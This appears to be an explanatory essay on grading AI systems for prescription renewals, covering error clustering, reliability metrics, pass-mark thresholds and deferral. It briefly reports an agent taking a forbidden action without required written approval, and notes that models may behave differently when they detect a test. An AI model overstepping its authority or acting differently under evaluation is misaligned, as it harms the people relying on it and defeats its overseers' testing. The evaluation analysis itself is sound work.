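With p = 0.05 and r = 0.15, a model that has failed one variant has about a 19% chance of failing the next. That is almost four times the original risk, but the model will still probably get the next variant right. Another model might also fail about 5% of prompts, but because it has mastered 95% of the skills and lacks the rest. If it gets 99% of prompts right on the skills it has mastered and 20% on the others, it has a 65% chance of failing the next variant after failing one. A mastery grade relies on this second pattern, and the real models were far from it.

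Their errors clustered mostly on individual prompts. If every attempt by Claude Opus 5.5 had been independent, it would have passed all 16 in only 23% of families (0.912¹⁶). If results had been correlated across attempts at the same prompt but independent across the four prompts, it would have done so in 59% (0.878⁴). It actually did so in 63%, so correlation between prompts in the same family added only about four points. For each of the top 12 models, 61% to 85% of the families with any failures had them on just one of the four prompts.

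Different models often failed the same prompt. In one family of spatial puzzles, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant. That variant produced 78 wrong answers in 108 runs, while the other three prompts together produced 11. Something in it evidently made it harder, even though reviewers had judged the family's logic consistent. So "skill" may be too coarse a label. The clinic's system might recognize every patient whose record says "pregnant" and miss the one whose record says her last period was ten weeks ago. Shared errors also make a second vendor's model less useful as a check on the first.

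There are several reasons not to conclude that AI errors never cluster by skill:

- The researchers chose prompts that some model had failed. They kept an original only if at least one of five models got it wrong in four tries, and a variant only if at least one of seven models failed it. This left out families that every model found easy. With smaller differences between families, the correlation will tend to be lower than it would be on ordinary tasks.
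- About 73% of the wrong answers were errors of visual perception. A model that miscounts overlapping keys on a ring may have a perfectly good concept of counting.
- The best models failed few prompts, so their correlations depend on a small number of cases.

The selection doesn't explain everything, though. Sixteen of the 18 models came out after the researchers finished collecting prompts, and the top models did about as well on the originals as on the variants.

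Other tests have found failures that cluster by type. In *CoworkerBench*, Barres, Mekala and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents a simulated workday with coworkers played by another language model. On the checks of whether an agent kept a confidence, a model's failure rate on half of the tasks predicted its rate on the other half well, with a reliability of 0.74 (1 is perfect). *DMAIC-Bench* (2026) gave agents three attempts at analytical tasks, which it groups by the kind of decision required. In the "divert" group, 11 of 13 agents had no task on which they got every decision right in all three attempts.

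A clinic should therefore expect both kinds of error. Grading the system skill by skill may show that it handles a whole class of patients badly, but will not detect a single odd record that it misreads every time unless the exam includes that record or one very like it.

### Different things are hard for people and models

For the human baseline in *Humanity's First Exam*, four people answered each original prompt with pen and paper. They were right 80.3% of the time on the 315 candidate prompts. The researchers then dropped every family in which fewer than three of the four people had solved the original, and removed others that were ambiguous or faulty. On the remaining 136 originals, people were right 90.8% of the time and typically took about a minute.

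People did worst on mathematical and step-by-step tasks (76%) and best on visual ones (84%). For models the order was reversed, with 98% on the mathematical tasks and 83% on the visual ones. Only the order can be compared, not the percentages, because the human figures cover all 315 candidates and the model figures cover only the final 136. Human and model accuracy were also negatively correlated (−0.64) across 19 narrower kinds of task. People had the most trouble with logical deduction, which models nearly always got right, while models struggled with counting objects and reading text in pictures, which people found easy.

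Even when people agreed that a prompt was easy, models were no more likely to get it right. Models got 89% right on the original prompts that all four people had solved and 93% on those that one person had missed. A pharmacist who writes exam cases to be hard for a colleague may therefore overlook the ones that the system will fail. Choosing cases by how often they come up and how much harm a mistake would do is safer than choosing them by how difficult they seem.

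### What more reasoning fixes

Many current models can vary how much reasoning they write out before they answer. With more reasoning, the score for all 16 attempts rose from 74.3% to 92.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra and from 35.3% to 67.6% for Claude Sonnet 5.5, while Gemini 4 Neon did about equally well either way. A little reasoning often provided most of the benefit. Gemini 3.6 Flash, for example, scored 8.0% with none, 36.6% with a small amount and 44.7% with a lot.

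More reasoning helped mainly on symbolic and verbal tasks. It raised Gemini 4 Carbon's family score from 55.1% to 97.5% on mathematical tasks but only from 66.8% to 69.9% on visual ones. If a model has misread a number in a scanned letter, reasoning longer about the wrong number won't help much.

More reasoning also did less to keep agents within their authority than to make them take required actions. In one of Barres and colleagues' tasks, an agent rearranging a television schedule may not offer an advertiser a replacement slot until the sales manager has agreed in writing. GPT-6.2 Astra, at its highest level of reasoning, broke this rule on two of three simulated days. Across nine models, more reasoning reduced failures to take required actions by 30%, but reduced forbidden actions by only 10%. Refusing to renew propranolol for a woman with asthma means refraining from a forbidden action,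 so a clinic shouldn't assume that a higher reasoning setting will make such refusals much more reliable.

Reasoning may do more to reduce models' sensitivity to wording when problems are hard. *FormInv* (2026) measured how much rewording mathematical problems changed nine models' results. Reasoning had no consistent effect on problems of medium difficulty, but on hard theorems the two reasoning models' results varied least.

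### Measuring the reliability of agents

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, adapted ideas from aviation, nuclear power and other industries to AI agents. They divide reliability into four dimensions with 12 measures in total:

- Consistency covers whether repeated runs end the same way, take similar steps and use similar resources.
- Robustness compares an agent's accuracy under changed conditions with its normal accuracy. The changes include failed tools, different data formats and reworded instructions.
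- Predictability covers whether an agent's stated confidence is a good guide to its success.
- Safety covers how often an agent breaks a rule and how serious the consequences are.

The formula for consistent outcomes is

C = average over tasks of (2p − 1)²

where p is the share of runs in which the agent succeeds at a task. A task scores 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. A system that always succeeds on the same 80% of renewals and always fails on the rest therefore scores 1, while one that succeeds on four of every five attempts at each renewal scores 0.36. The first system's failures are easier to find and send to a doctor.

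Predictability includes two properties that are easy to confuse. Calibration is the match between stated confidence and how often the agent is right. To measure it, the researchers sort answers into groups with similar confidence and calculate

calibration = 1 − Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

where n_b is the number of answers in group b and N is the total. Discrimination is the chance that a randomly chosen success has a higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen failure.

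Imagine two systems that are each right on 80 of 100 renewals. One assigns 80% confidence to every answer, so its calibration is perfect, but its confidence doesn't help anyone find the 20 errors. The other assigns 99% to its correct answers and 95% to its wrong ones. Its calibration is only about 0.80, but its discrimination is perfect, so the clinic could catch all the errors by sending every case below 97% to a doctor. Discrimination matters more than calibration for deciding which cases to hand over.

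Rabanser and colleagues ran 15 models, released from early 2024 to mid-2026, five times on each task from two benchmarks. One, GAIA, has 165 open-ended tasks that involve web research and working with files. The other simulates airline customer service, and the team used only the 26 tasks that had passed an independent check for errors. Accuracy rose steadily over the 24 months, but overall reliability improved only a little, with moderate gains in customer service and almost none on GAIA. Calibration and safety improved noticeably, but consistency improved little. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Discrimination, which is how well a model's confidence separates its successes from its failures, improved in customer service but not on GAIA. Even in customer service, only two models, both versions of Claude, reported confidence that was of some use in picking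 out failures.

Part of the lag comes from how consistency is measured. An agent that always fails a task gets a consistency score of 1. If a better version succeeds four times out of five, the score drops to 0.36, although every user would prefer that version. Pass^k doesn't have this problem, because it rises whenever the chance of success does. The study also used only one harness per benchmark, and its newest models are older than the best ones of late 2026.

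More recent results with pass^k also show a large gap. In Barres and colleagues' simulated workdays, the best agent, GPT-6.2 Astra, completed 84.0% of tasks at least once in three runs but only 50.0% in all three. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) tested agents 20 times on each of 507 business tasks. Kimi K3 completed 93.9% of the tasks at least once but only 17.6% all 20 times. GPT-6 Astra ranked fifth on a single attempt but second when all 20 had to succeed, so a clinic that chose a system by its average success rate could choose a less reliable one.

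A model can give consistent answers that are often wrong. *Can I Take Another Dose?* (2026) tested eight models on whether someone could safely take more of an over-the-counter medicine. GPT-5.6 Terra was the most consistent, at 93.6% over five runs, but only 54.8% of its answers were right, compared with 49.6% for always answering "no". Two older models had almost the same accuracy, 53.0% and 54.3%, but their false approval rates were 14.0% and 48.2%. For a prescribing clinic, the difference in false approvals matters far more than the difference in accuracy.

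Models can also state high confidence in wrong medical answers. In *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models* (2026), models working without reference material were right 73.5% of the time. Their stated confidence averaged 94.9% for right answers and 86.8% for wrong ones.

### How a good average can hide weak spots

Gans explains with a simple picture why users may meet more errors than an average suggests. A bridge has two kinds of span between its pylons, one 2 meters long and the other 8 meters, in equal numbers. Pylons stand for tasks that the AI has learned to do correctly. Between them it has to fill in answers from what it knows nearby, and it is least reliable in the middle of a long span. The average span is 5 meters. But someone crossing the bridge spends 20% of the distance on short spans and 80% on long ones, so the average span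 underfoot is

0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.8 meters

Statisticians call this the inspection paradox. A user who can tolerate an average span of up to 6 meters would accept the bridge based on the engineer's average of 5, even though the relevant figure, the average span that users encounter, is above 6.

The full model places tasks along a line and scatters the learned ones at random, with an average of λ per unit of length. If a task at x lies between learned tasks at a and b, the expected squared error of the AI's answer is

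(x − a)(b − x) / (b − a)

The expected error is zero at either end of a gap and largest in the middle. The average gap length is 1/λ, but the gap containing a randomly chosen task has an average length of 2/λ. The expected error for a random task is therefore 1/(3λ), twice the figure calculated from the average gap. If q is the largest average error at which the AI is still worth using, a user who can't see where the gaps are should adopt it only if q ≥ 1/(3λ).

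A user who can see the gaps is much better off, because they can use the AI where it is reliable and do the rest themselves. Even a system that is too unreliable to use on everything then has some value. To see the gaps, the clinic needs a signal for which renewals to send to a doctor. Rabanser and colleagues' results on discrimination suggest that an agent's own confidence is often too weak a signal for this.

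Gans also argues that larger models stay jagged. Doubling the number of pylons shortens the spans to 1 and 4 meters, but people still spend 80% of the distance on the longer ones. The relative unevenness stays the same, but the absolute risk falls. The span a person is on now averages 3.4 meters, which the user with a limit of 6 meters would accept.

Gans's model is theoretical, and it assumes that users' tasks are spread evenly along the line. Developers probably train their systems most heavily on what people commonly ask. If so, most requests fall where the pylons are close together, and the average user does better than Gans predicts. But a question about a patient with a rare combination of conditions would still fall in the middle of a long span between pylons.

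It also assumes that the error changes gradually, so that similar tasks have similar reliability. The weak correlation within families in *Humanity's First Exam* fits this assumption poorly. Perhaps prompts that look similar to people are very different for a model. If so, a clinic that has watched its system handle one patient well has learned less than it thinks about how the system will handle the next patient who seems similar.

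### A rising floor and inconsistent people

The case for relying on the best models is stronger than a list of their failures suggests. GPT-6.2 Astra's 92.4% comes from prompts that the researchers chose because models fail them, and the model would presumably do better on a random sample of equally simple questions. Progress has also been fast. GPT-5.6 Sol, which the researchers did not use to select the prompts, passed all 16 attempts in 54.2% of families, and its successor GPT-6.2 Sol did so in 86.9%. Rabanser and colleagues accept that a perfectly accurate model would be perfectly reliable, but argue that current agents are far from perfect accuracy on realistic tasks. The best models are now fairly close to it on elementary tasks.

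People also make mistakes on these tasks. They scored 90.8% on the final originals, below the single-attempt score of each of the 12 top models, even though the researchers had removed every prompt that people found difficult. The researchers attributed all 50 human misses to the people rather than to the prompts. Nobody tested people on the variants or on repeated attempts, so no human figure is comparable to the 92.4%. A person with an independent 90.8% chance on each of four variants would get all four right only about 68% of the time.

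Professionals also had trouble with Barres and colleagues' workdays. Those who worked alone met 39.6% of the checks and fully passed 6.2% of the days. They were at a disadvantage because they were new to the company and the clock ran eight times faster than normal. On average, the agents scored 26 points higher than the professionals on technical checks and 21 points higher on most checks that involved other people. On discretion and fairness, the agents were only one point ahead, too small a difference to be sure of.

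But two workers with the same error rate may not be equally safe. *Cognitive Dark Matter* (2026) points out that competent adults can compensate for their weaknesses, and argues that the type of failure matters as well as the rate. A pharmacist who knows that she misreads similar drug names can check them twice. The clinic could measure part of this difference by giving both its pharmacists and its AI system disguised repeats of old requests, mixed in with their normal work. It could then compare how often each gets every version of a request right and how often each asks for help before making a mistake.

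## Setting the pass mark

So far, nothing justifies the clinic's pass mark of 92%. A sound pass mark depends on how much the clinic gains from a right renewal, how much it loses from a wrong one, and how much evidence it has that the system's renewals are right often enough.

### From costs to a threshold

For each request, the system can either renew the prescription or defer, which means handing the case to a doctor. Let B be the gain from a right renewal and C the loss from a wrong one, both compared with deferral. If q is the chance that a renewal would be right, the expected gain from acting is

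qB − (1 − q)C

Deferral counts as zero, so acting is better when this is positive, which happens when

q > C / (B + C)

Suppose a correct renewal saves a doctor ten minutes, which the clinic counts as one unit. A wrong renewal of a moisturizing cream might lead to a rash and an extra appointment, a loss of four units. A wrong renewal of propranolol is sometimes harmless and sometimes fatal, and the clinic puts the average loss at 499 units.

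| Renewal | Gain if right (B) | Loss if wrong (C) | Threshold | Is a system that is right 94% of the time good enough? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moisturizing cream | 1 | 4 | 80% | Yes |
| Propranolol | 1 | 499 | 99.8% | No |

The same grade is high enough to license one renewal but not the other. The rule can also be used to find how much worse an error must be than a success is good to justify a given pass mark. A pass mark of 92% makes sense if a wrong renewal is 11.5 times as bad as a right one is good, and the 95% that tutoring systems often use would imply a ratio of 19.

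Doctors have long used the same reasoning to decide whether to treat a patient who may not have the disease. *The threshold model revisited* traces it to a model by Pauker and Kassirer. If treatment helps a sick patient nine times as much as it harms a healthy one, the doctor should treat when the chance of disease is above 10%. In *How do physicians decide to treat*, Djulbegovic, Elqayam and colleagues (2014) gave 41 participants, nearly all practicing physicians, written cases with different ratios of benefit to harm. Fewer chose to treat when the ratio was lower, as the rule predicts. But a theory that added intuition and regret explained their choices better than the calculation alone, so if a clinic asks its doctors to estimate C, their answers may partly reflect fear of being responsible for the decision.

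Prescribers also distinguish between low-risk and high-risk refills. *The Clinician's Veto* (LaRocco, Tan and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 136 American prescribers about AI that prescribes without a clinician's approval. For patients without complex conditions, 23.5% supported it for refills of low-risk drugs, and at most 5% supported it for refills of high-risk drugs.

The q in the rule is the share of the system's renewals that are right, which can differ from its exam score. Suppose 100 of the clinic's 500 written cases are patients who should not get the drug, and the system makes 30 errors, for a score of 94%. If all 30 are needless refusals, every renewal it makes is right. If all 30 are dangerous approvals, 30 of its 430 renewals, or 7%, are wrong.

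B and C also depend on what happens when the system defers. If the doctor's queue is a week long and the patient has two days of tablets left, a correct renewal is worth much more than ten minutes, and the threshold falls. When checking is quick and a mistake would be terrible, the threshold is close to 100%, which is why the surgeon who knew which kidney to remove should still have read the notes.

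### How many clean cases a pass mark needs

A system that fails at a rate p gets through n independent cases without a failure with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p that makes this probability 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, credits this "rule of three" to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand. According to the survey *Physical AI* (2026), a robot that completes 20 trials without a failure could still have a failure rate of up to 13.9%. After 50 trials without a failure, the rate could be up to 5.8%. For 250 cases without a failure, the upper bound is about 1.2%, which is low enough for the cream but not for propranolol.

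| Pass mark | Highest acceptable failure rate | Clean cases needed |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 20% | 14 |
| 92% | 8% | 36 |
| 99% | 1% | 299 |
| 99.8% | 0.2% | 1,497 |
| 99.99% | 0.01% | 29,956 |

Engineers call a test of this kind a reliability demonstration, and *Zero-failure testing of binary classifiers* (2024) applies it to programs that sort cases into two classes. The 95% means that a system with a failure rate above the bound would have had less than a 5% chance of finishing the test with no failures. It doesn't mean that the system has a 95% chance of being good enough.

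The clinic may want stronger evidence than 299 clean cases. Suppose it thinks the system's failure rate is equally likely to be 1% or 0.5%, and that licensing the system if the rate is 1% would be 100 times as bad as needlessly delaying it if the rate is 0.5%. By Kaur's calculation, the clinic then needs 915 clean cases.

Requiring zero failures also rejects many good systems. One with a true failure rate of 0.5%, half the permitted 1%, has only a 22% chance of completing 299 cases without a failure. Allowing one failure raises the number of cases needed to 473 and this system's chance of passing to 32%. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) similarly finds, for self-driving cars, that one more failure greatly increases the testing needed for the same confidence.

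The clinic's own system got 470 of 500 cases right, or 94%. The 95% lower bound is about 91.9%, so the evidence falls just short of showing that the system meets a pass mark of 92%.

### What breaks the calculation

The rule of three counts every failure equally. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, measure risk as the chance of a violation multiplied by its average severity, and warn that most failures of AI agents are benign while a few are catastrophic. Suppose 99 of every 100 wrong renewals do five units of harm and the other does 5,000. The average is about 55, which puts the pass mark at 98.2%. But a clinic that had seen 30 errors would have a 74% chance of having seen no severe ones, in which case it would estimate the average harm at five units and set the pass mark at 83%.

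A clinic needs far fewer tests if it deliberately tests the dangerous cases. If one request in 200 comes from a patient who should not get the drug, 300 random requests will include only one or two such patients. If the clinic instead tests 300 of these patients and sees no wrong approvals, it can put the system's failure rate on them below about 1%. Since they make up 0.5% of requests, wrong approvals should then occur in fewer than one request in 20,000. Showing the same thing with random testing would take about 60,000 requests with no wrong approvals. Testing the dangerous cases works only if the clinic knows how common such patients are and the 300 it tests are typical of them.

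Cases may also depend on one another. If the clinic writes 25 basic cases and makes ten versions of each, the system will tend to get all the versions of a case right or all of them wrong. A standard correction divides the number of cases by

1 + (m − 1)ρ

where m is the number of versions and ρ is the correlation between results on versions of the same case. With m = 10 and ρ = 0.1, the 250 cases are worth about 132, and the bound rises from 1.2% to about 2.3%. Kaur regards this as an approximation, but dependence always weakens a clean result.

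Even a large, independent sample describes only the population it came from. A system might fail on 10% of patients with kidney disease and 0.5% of other patients. If 2% of the test patients have kidney disease, the overall failure rate is about 0.7%. If the clinic using the system then takes on a nursing home and the share of its patients with kidney disease rises to 30%, the failure rate becomes about 3.4%, although the system hasn't changed.

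When the system does change, the old results may no longer apply. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) suggests how much to repeat. If only the target or the costs change, the clinic can redo the calculation with its existing results. If the clinic changes what counts as a success, it can regrade saved runs, provided they contain the necessary information. A material change to the model, its tools or the patients requires a new test. A model may also behave differently when it detects signs of a test, which makes test results a weaker guide to deployment.

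### How examiners set cut scores

Professional exams also need pass marks, which examiners call cut scores. In the Angoff method, a panel of experts imagines a candidate who is only just competent. For each question, every expert estimates the chance that this candidate would answer correctly, and the average of the estimates becomes the cut score. *Reconsidering the Cut Score of Korean National Medical Licensing Examination* objects that these chances are practically impossible to estimate, and describes setting a cut score as more policy-making than mathematics.

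The contrasting-groups method uses real results instead. Examiners give the test to one group they consider competent and one they don't, plot each group's scores as a curve, and set the cut score where the curves cross. *Using a novel virtual-reality simulator to assess performance in lumbar puncture* reports a cut score of 16 points using this method. At that score, 22 of 73 novices passed and 5 of 19 experienced physicians failed, so more than a quarter of each group was misclassified.

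Examiners can move the pass mark if passing an unfit system is worse than failing a fit one, or the reverse. Suppose unfit systems score 80% on average and fit ones 95%, with a standard deviation of five points in both groups. The two groups' score curves cross at 87.5%, where about 7% of unfit systems pass and 7% of fit ones fail. At a mark of 92%, fewer than 1% of unfit systems pass, but 27% of fit ones fail. With small groups, the observed error rates are unreliable. *Contrasting groups' standard setting for consequences analysis in validity studies* finds that these rates are very sensitive to outliers, and recommends also reporting rates calculated from fitted curves.

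The pass mark also depends on the method used to set it. In *Comparison of standard-setting methods for the Korean Radiological Technologist Licensing Examination* (Park, Ahn and colleagues, 2018), six professors set pass marks for the same 250 questions. The Angoff method gave 71.27 out of 100, while three other methods gave between 62 and 64.49. *AI-Assisted Angoff Standard Setting for Multiple-Choice Examinations in Medical Education* says there is no "gold standard" for choosing among such results.

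The exam tests competence that training and supervised practice have also tested, whereas the threshold C/(B+C) applies to success at the work itself. A cut score of 71 therefore doesn't allow a technologist to get 29% of X-rays wrong. The clinic can treat its exam score as a success rate at work only if the exam closely resembles the work.

The Angoff method also transfers poorly to AI. Pharmacists know what a barely competent pharmacist is like, having met many, but they have never met a barely competent AI system, and questions that are easy for people can be hard for models. The contrasting groups method is more promising because the clinic could sort systems into fit and unfit by their later error rates in supervised use, though it would first need results from many systems.

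### Licensing each case instead of the system

The clinic could instead apply the threshold to each request, letting the system act when its confidence is high enough and defer otherwise. A system that is right on 94% of all requests might be right on 99.9% of those where its confidence is highest.

Rajesh, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching LLMs to Recommend and Defer in Underrepresented Epilepsy Care*, tested this on prescriptions for children with epilepsy in Uganda. Their system reads the notes on a child and predicts which drugs the doctor prescribed. It makes the prediction with several versions of its instructions, gives more weight to versions that did well on earlier patients, and takes its confidence from how far they agree. These are the results for the second of two groups of patients:

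| Confidence needed to act | Share of cases the system handles | Agreement with the doctor |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 75% |
| 0.85 | 56% | 92% |
| 0.90 | 40% | 96% |
| 0.95 | 18% | 99% |

A higher threshold means fewer disagreements but more work for doctors. The table also shows why a good average isn't enough to justify a threshold. Lowering the threshold from 0.90 to 0.85 lets the system handle 16 more cases in every 100, and it still agrees with the doctor on 92% of all the cases it handles. But it agrees on only about 13 of the added 16, or roughly 80%. If a wrong prescription is nine times as bad as a right one is good, each prescription needs at least a 90% chance of being right, so the system should defer the added cases to a doctor.

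The results measure agreement with the treating doctor, who may have chosen a drug because it was cheap or in stock. Rajesh and colleagues add that a clinic would have to set its threshold before use and recheck it as its patients change, and that nobody has validated the system for prescribing on its own.

How much a clinic should value coverage depends on how the harm of a wrong action compares with the benefit of a right one. The survey *Evaluating Medical LLMs by Levels of Autonomy* (2025) favors a system that handles 20% of tasks with 99% accuracy over one that handles 80% with 80% accuracy. If each right action gains B and each wrong one loses C, the first system gains 19.8B − 0.2C per 100 tasks and the second gains 64B − 16C. The first is therefore better only if C is more than about 2.8 times B, which is surely true of propranolol but may not be true of the cream.

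Confidence can matter as much as accuracy. Chatrath and colleagues tested 16 AI systems on 750 audits of patient records, with questions such as whether a patient developed kidney injury within 48 hours of a scan. Half the cases served to choose each system's confidence threshold and the other half to test it. The reliability of system and reviewers together is

R = c × a + (1 − c) × h

where c is the share of cases the system handles alone, a is its accuracy on those, and h is the reviewers' accuracy on the rest, which the researchers assumed to be 90%. Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.4 had almost the same accuracy without review, 72.5% and 72.8%. To meet a target of 76%, Sonnet had to send 29.6% of cases to a person and GPT-5.4 had to send 39.2%. Sonnet's stated confidence was better at separating its right answers from its wrong ones.

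Another system, GLM-5.2, reached 76.2% with very little review, but its lower bound was 72.5%, so it did not qualify. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave only five different confidence levels, and the researchers found no threshold that would let it handle any cases alone. The 76% target is far too low for prescribing. Under the assumption about reviewers, no system could get above 90%, however much it deferred. The clinic should also measure how often its own doctors are right about the cases they receive.

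This requires a confidence signal that works on the clinic's own cases. Here too, ranking cases well matters more than calibration, because the clinic can choose its threshold from test results instead of relying on the stated confidence. In *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026), small models checked their own answers. On science questions, this reduced one model's error rate on its most confident 80% of answers from 36.9% to 27.1%. On questions designed to elicit common misconceptions, the rate fell only from 44.4% to 39.5%, and a simpler measure of confidence did better.

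Another study, *Calibrated Evidence Inference With a Small, Permissively Licensed Open Model* (2026), shows how good such a signal can be. Its model got 7.3% of 1,218 test questions wrong, but the error rate was only 2.6% on the 80% of questions where it was most confident, and it made no errors on the top 427. By the rule of three, the true failure rate on questions like those 427 could still be as high as about 0.7%. So the clinic has to test the cases that the system will handle alone, and for propranolol it would need about 1,500 of them without an error.

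Stating the threshold in a system's instructions can make the system more careful, but it doesn't guarantee that the system will meet the threshold. Most popular benchmarks give "I don't know" no more credit than a wrong answer, so they reward guessing. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) proposes exams that state a threshold and penalize wrong answers. A model might be told to answer only if it is more than 90% confident, with one point for a right answer, none for "I don't know" and a loss of nine for a wrong one. He, He and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, trained a small model with rewards of this kind. When they raised the stated target from 10% to 90%, the model declined 49% of questions instead of 19%, and its accuracy on the rest rose from 68% to 81%, still short of the 90% target.

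### What a concept grade adds to task results

Once the clinic has 1,500 clean results from its own requests, a test of whether the system understands "contraindication" may be useful only for predicting how it will handle cases those results don't cover, such as a newly approved drug. Kaur similarly distinguishes a model that has learned to refuse particular wordings from one that reliably avoids the harm behind them. Both may pass the same test, and the only way to tell them apart is to test them on new variants.

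Whether a concept grade predicts performance on unfamiliar cases is an empirical question. Researchers could take 30 AI systems and 20 medical concepts, including contraindication, and do the following for each of the 600 pairs:

1. Test the system on 300 routine tasks that depend on the concept.
2. Ask 50 questions of mixed kinds about the concept itself, from defining it to inventing examples.
3. Give the system 50 more routine tasks, as a comparison.
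4. Measure how often it fails on unfamiliar tasks, such as those involving a drug that came on the market after its training.

They would then predict the failures in step 4 twice, once from all 350 routine tasks and once from the first 300 plus the concept questions. The extra routine tasks are essential because any 50 additional answers might improve a prediction a little. The researchers should also compare concepts within each system. Stronger models tend to do better on everything, so a concept grade could appear to predict failures across systems when it reflects only general ability. If a system fails unfamiliar tasks more often on the concepts where its grades are low, general ability can't explain the difference.

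Suppose, among pairs with no failures on routine tasks, those with high concept grades failed on 1% of unfamiliar tasks and those with low grades on 6%. The clinic could then let a system with a high grade renew a new low-risk drug while the clinic collected results, and send the same requests to a doctor if the grade was low. It could also use the contrasting-groups method to set a pass mark for the grade. If the two groups had the same failure rate, the clinic should drop the concept questions and spend the money on testing more renewals.

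## Granting permission in stages: patients, trainee doctors and an AI system in Utah

Doctors have long used judgments about what someone understands to decide what that person may do. They decide whether a confused patient can consent to surgery and what a trainee may do alone. Since January 2026, Utah has been trying something similar with an AI system that renews prescriptions.

### A patient's capacity to consent

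Doctors presume that an adult can decide about her own treatment. If they have reason to doubt it, they assess her capacity, which is the ability to make the decision in question. The psychiatrist Paul Appelbaum and the psychologist Thomas Grisso described four parts of this ability in 1988, and most assessments still use them:

- Understanding means grasping what the doctor has explained, such as what an operation involves and what could go wrong.
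- Appreciation means recognizing that the information applies to oneself.
- Reasoning means comparing the options in light of what one wants.
- Expressing a choice means stating a decision and keeping to it long enough for doctors to act on it.

In 1997, they and Carole Hill-Fotouhi published the MacCAT-T, an interview of 15 to 20 minutes that measures all four. The interviewer explains the patient's condition and the proposed treatment, asks her to put this in her own words, and scores each answer 0, 1 or 2. The last two columns give invented scores for two patients who refuse to have a gangrenous foot amputated.

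| Ability | What the interviewer asks about | Range | First patient | Second patient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding | The condition, the treatment, its benefits and risks | 0–6 | 6 | 4 |
| Appreciation | Whether she thinks she has the condition and might benefit from treatment | 0–4 | 0 | 4 |
| Reasoning | How she compared the options and their effects on her life | 0–8 | 6 | 4 |
| Expressing a choice | Her decision | 0–2 | 2 | 2 |

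Both patients' scores add up to 14 out of 20. The first can recite the dangers of gangrene but denies that she has it. She resembles Mary Northern, a Tennessee woman who was generally lucid but insisted that her gangrenous feet were only dirty. In 1978 a court found that Northern lacked the capacity to decide about treatment for them. The second patient is hazy on the details, but she knows that her foot is dying and would rather risk death than lose it. The MacCAT-T has no total score or pass mark, so the assessor has to consider each ability and then make a judgment.

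The abilities don't form a cumulative scale either. In Grisso and Appelbaum's 1995 study of hospital patients with schizophrenia, about a quarter did badly on any given measure, but about half did badly on at least one of the three, because different patients often did badly on different measures. A clinic could expect similar gaps in an AI system.

Capacity is also specific to each decision. In a 1993 English case, a man known as C, who had paranoid schizophrenia, refused to have his gangrenous leg amputated, although the surgeon gave him only a 15% chance of surviving without the operation. C falsely believed that he had had an international career in medicine. The judge still found that he understood what the doctors told him about the treatment, believed it and could weigh it, so his refusal stood. His delusions might have disqualified him from making many other decisions.

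Trained raters score the MacCAT-T very consistently. In the original study, the intraclass correlation, a measure of agreement for which 1 is perfect, was 0.99 for understanding, 0.91 for reasoning and 0.87 for appreciation. Doctors agree less well on the final judgment. Daniel Marson and colleagues showed five doctors videos of capacity interviews in a study published in 1997. The doctors agreed on 98% of their judgments about healthy older people, but on only 56% of those about people with mild Alzheimer's disease. Some of that agreement would have happened by chance, which a statistic called kappa takes into account:

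kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

For the Alzheimer's patients, kappa was 0.14, barely better than chance. In a later study, Marson's team had doctors apply specific legal standards, and agreement rose to 76%, with a kappa of 0.48. In 2005, Ruth Cairns and colleagues found that two interviewers using the MacCAT-T with psychiatric inpatients reached a kappa of 0.82 on whether a patient had capacity.

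Structured interviews help, but a high rate of agreement means little unless we know how many of the cases were hard. Doctors also often miss incapacity when they don't look for it. A 2011 review by Laura Sessums and colleagues found that doctors recognized only 42% of the patients who lacked capacity.

### Whether more risk demands more capacity

Lord Donaldson, an English judge, held in 1992 that more serious decisions require greater capacity. Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock had defended a similar rule in their book *Deciding for Others* (1989). In their view, a patient may have the capacity to accept a blood transfusion but not to refuse it, because a refusal could kill her.

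Critics such as the philosopher Mark Wicclair object that the patient has the same abilities and the same grasp of the facts whether she says yes or no. They add that a doctor could misuse the rule to overrule any patient who disagrees with him. Defenders reply that the assessment exists partly to protect people from disastrous mistakes, so it should be stricter where a mistake would be disastrous.

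Much of the rule survives if risk raises the evidence a doctor needs but leaves the ability itself unchanged. Suppose a doctor is 90% sure that a patient has capacity. Overruling a capable patient does one unit of harm. Following the wishes of an incapable patient does two units of harm if she is refusing a flu shot and 20 if she is refusing lifesaving surgery. By the reasoning used earlier for pass marks, the doctor should respect her refusal of the shot if he is more than 67% sure of her capacity, and her refusal of surgery if he is more than 95% sure. At 90%, he should therefore respect her refusal of the shot but not of the surgery. This also explains why consent and refusal can call for different levels of care, without supposing that the patient becomes less able when she refuses.

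An AI system needs better understanding to do a harder task, such as choosing a new drug. The evidence that it has this understanding must be stronger when the task is more dangerous, as renewing propranolol is compared with renewing a moisturizing cream.

Doctors presume that a patient has capacity because she has a right to make decisions about her own body, including foolish ones. The comparison with patients fails here, because a prescribing system has no similar claim to decide about other people's drugs. The clinic can therefore presume that the system is unfit until the evidence shows otherwise, as hospitals do with a new trainee.

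### Entrusting trainee doctors

In 2005, Olle ten Cate, a Dutch researcher in medical education, proposed that hospitals grant trainees independence one unit of work at a time. He called these units entrustable professional activities. The 13 that the Association of American Medical Colleges expects of new medical graduates include entering and discussing orders and prescriptions. For each unit, a trainee moves through five levels:

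1. The trainee only watches.
2. The trainee acts with a supervisor in the room.
3. The trainee acts with a supervisor who can come quickly.
4. The trainee acts alone, with distant oversight.
5. The trainee supervises others.

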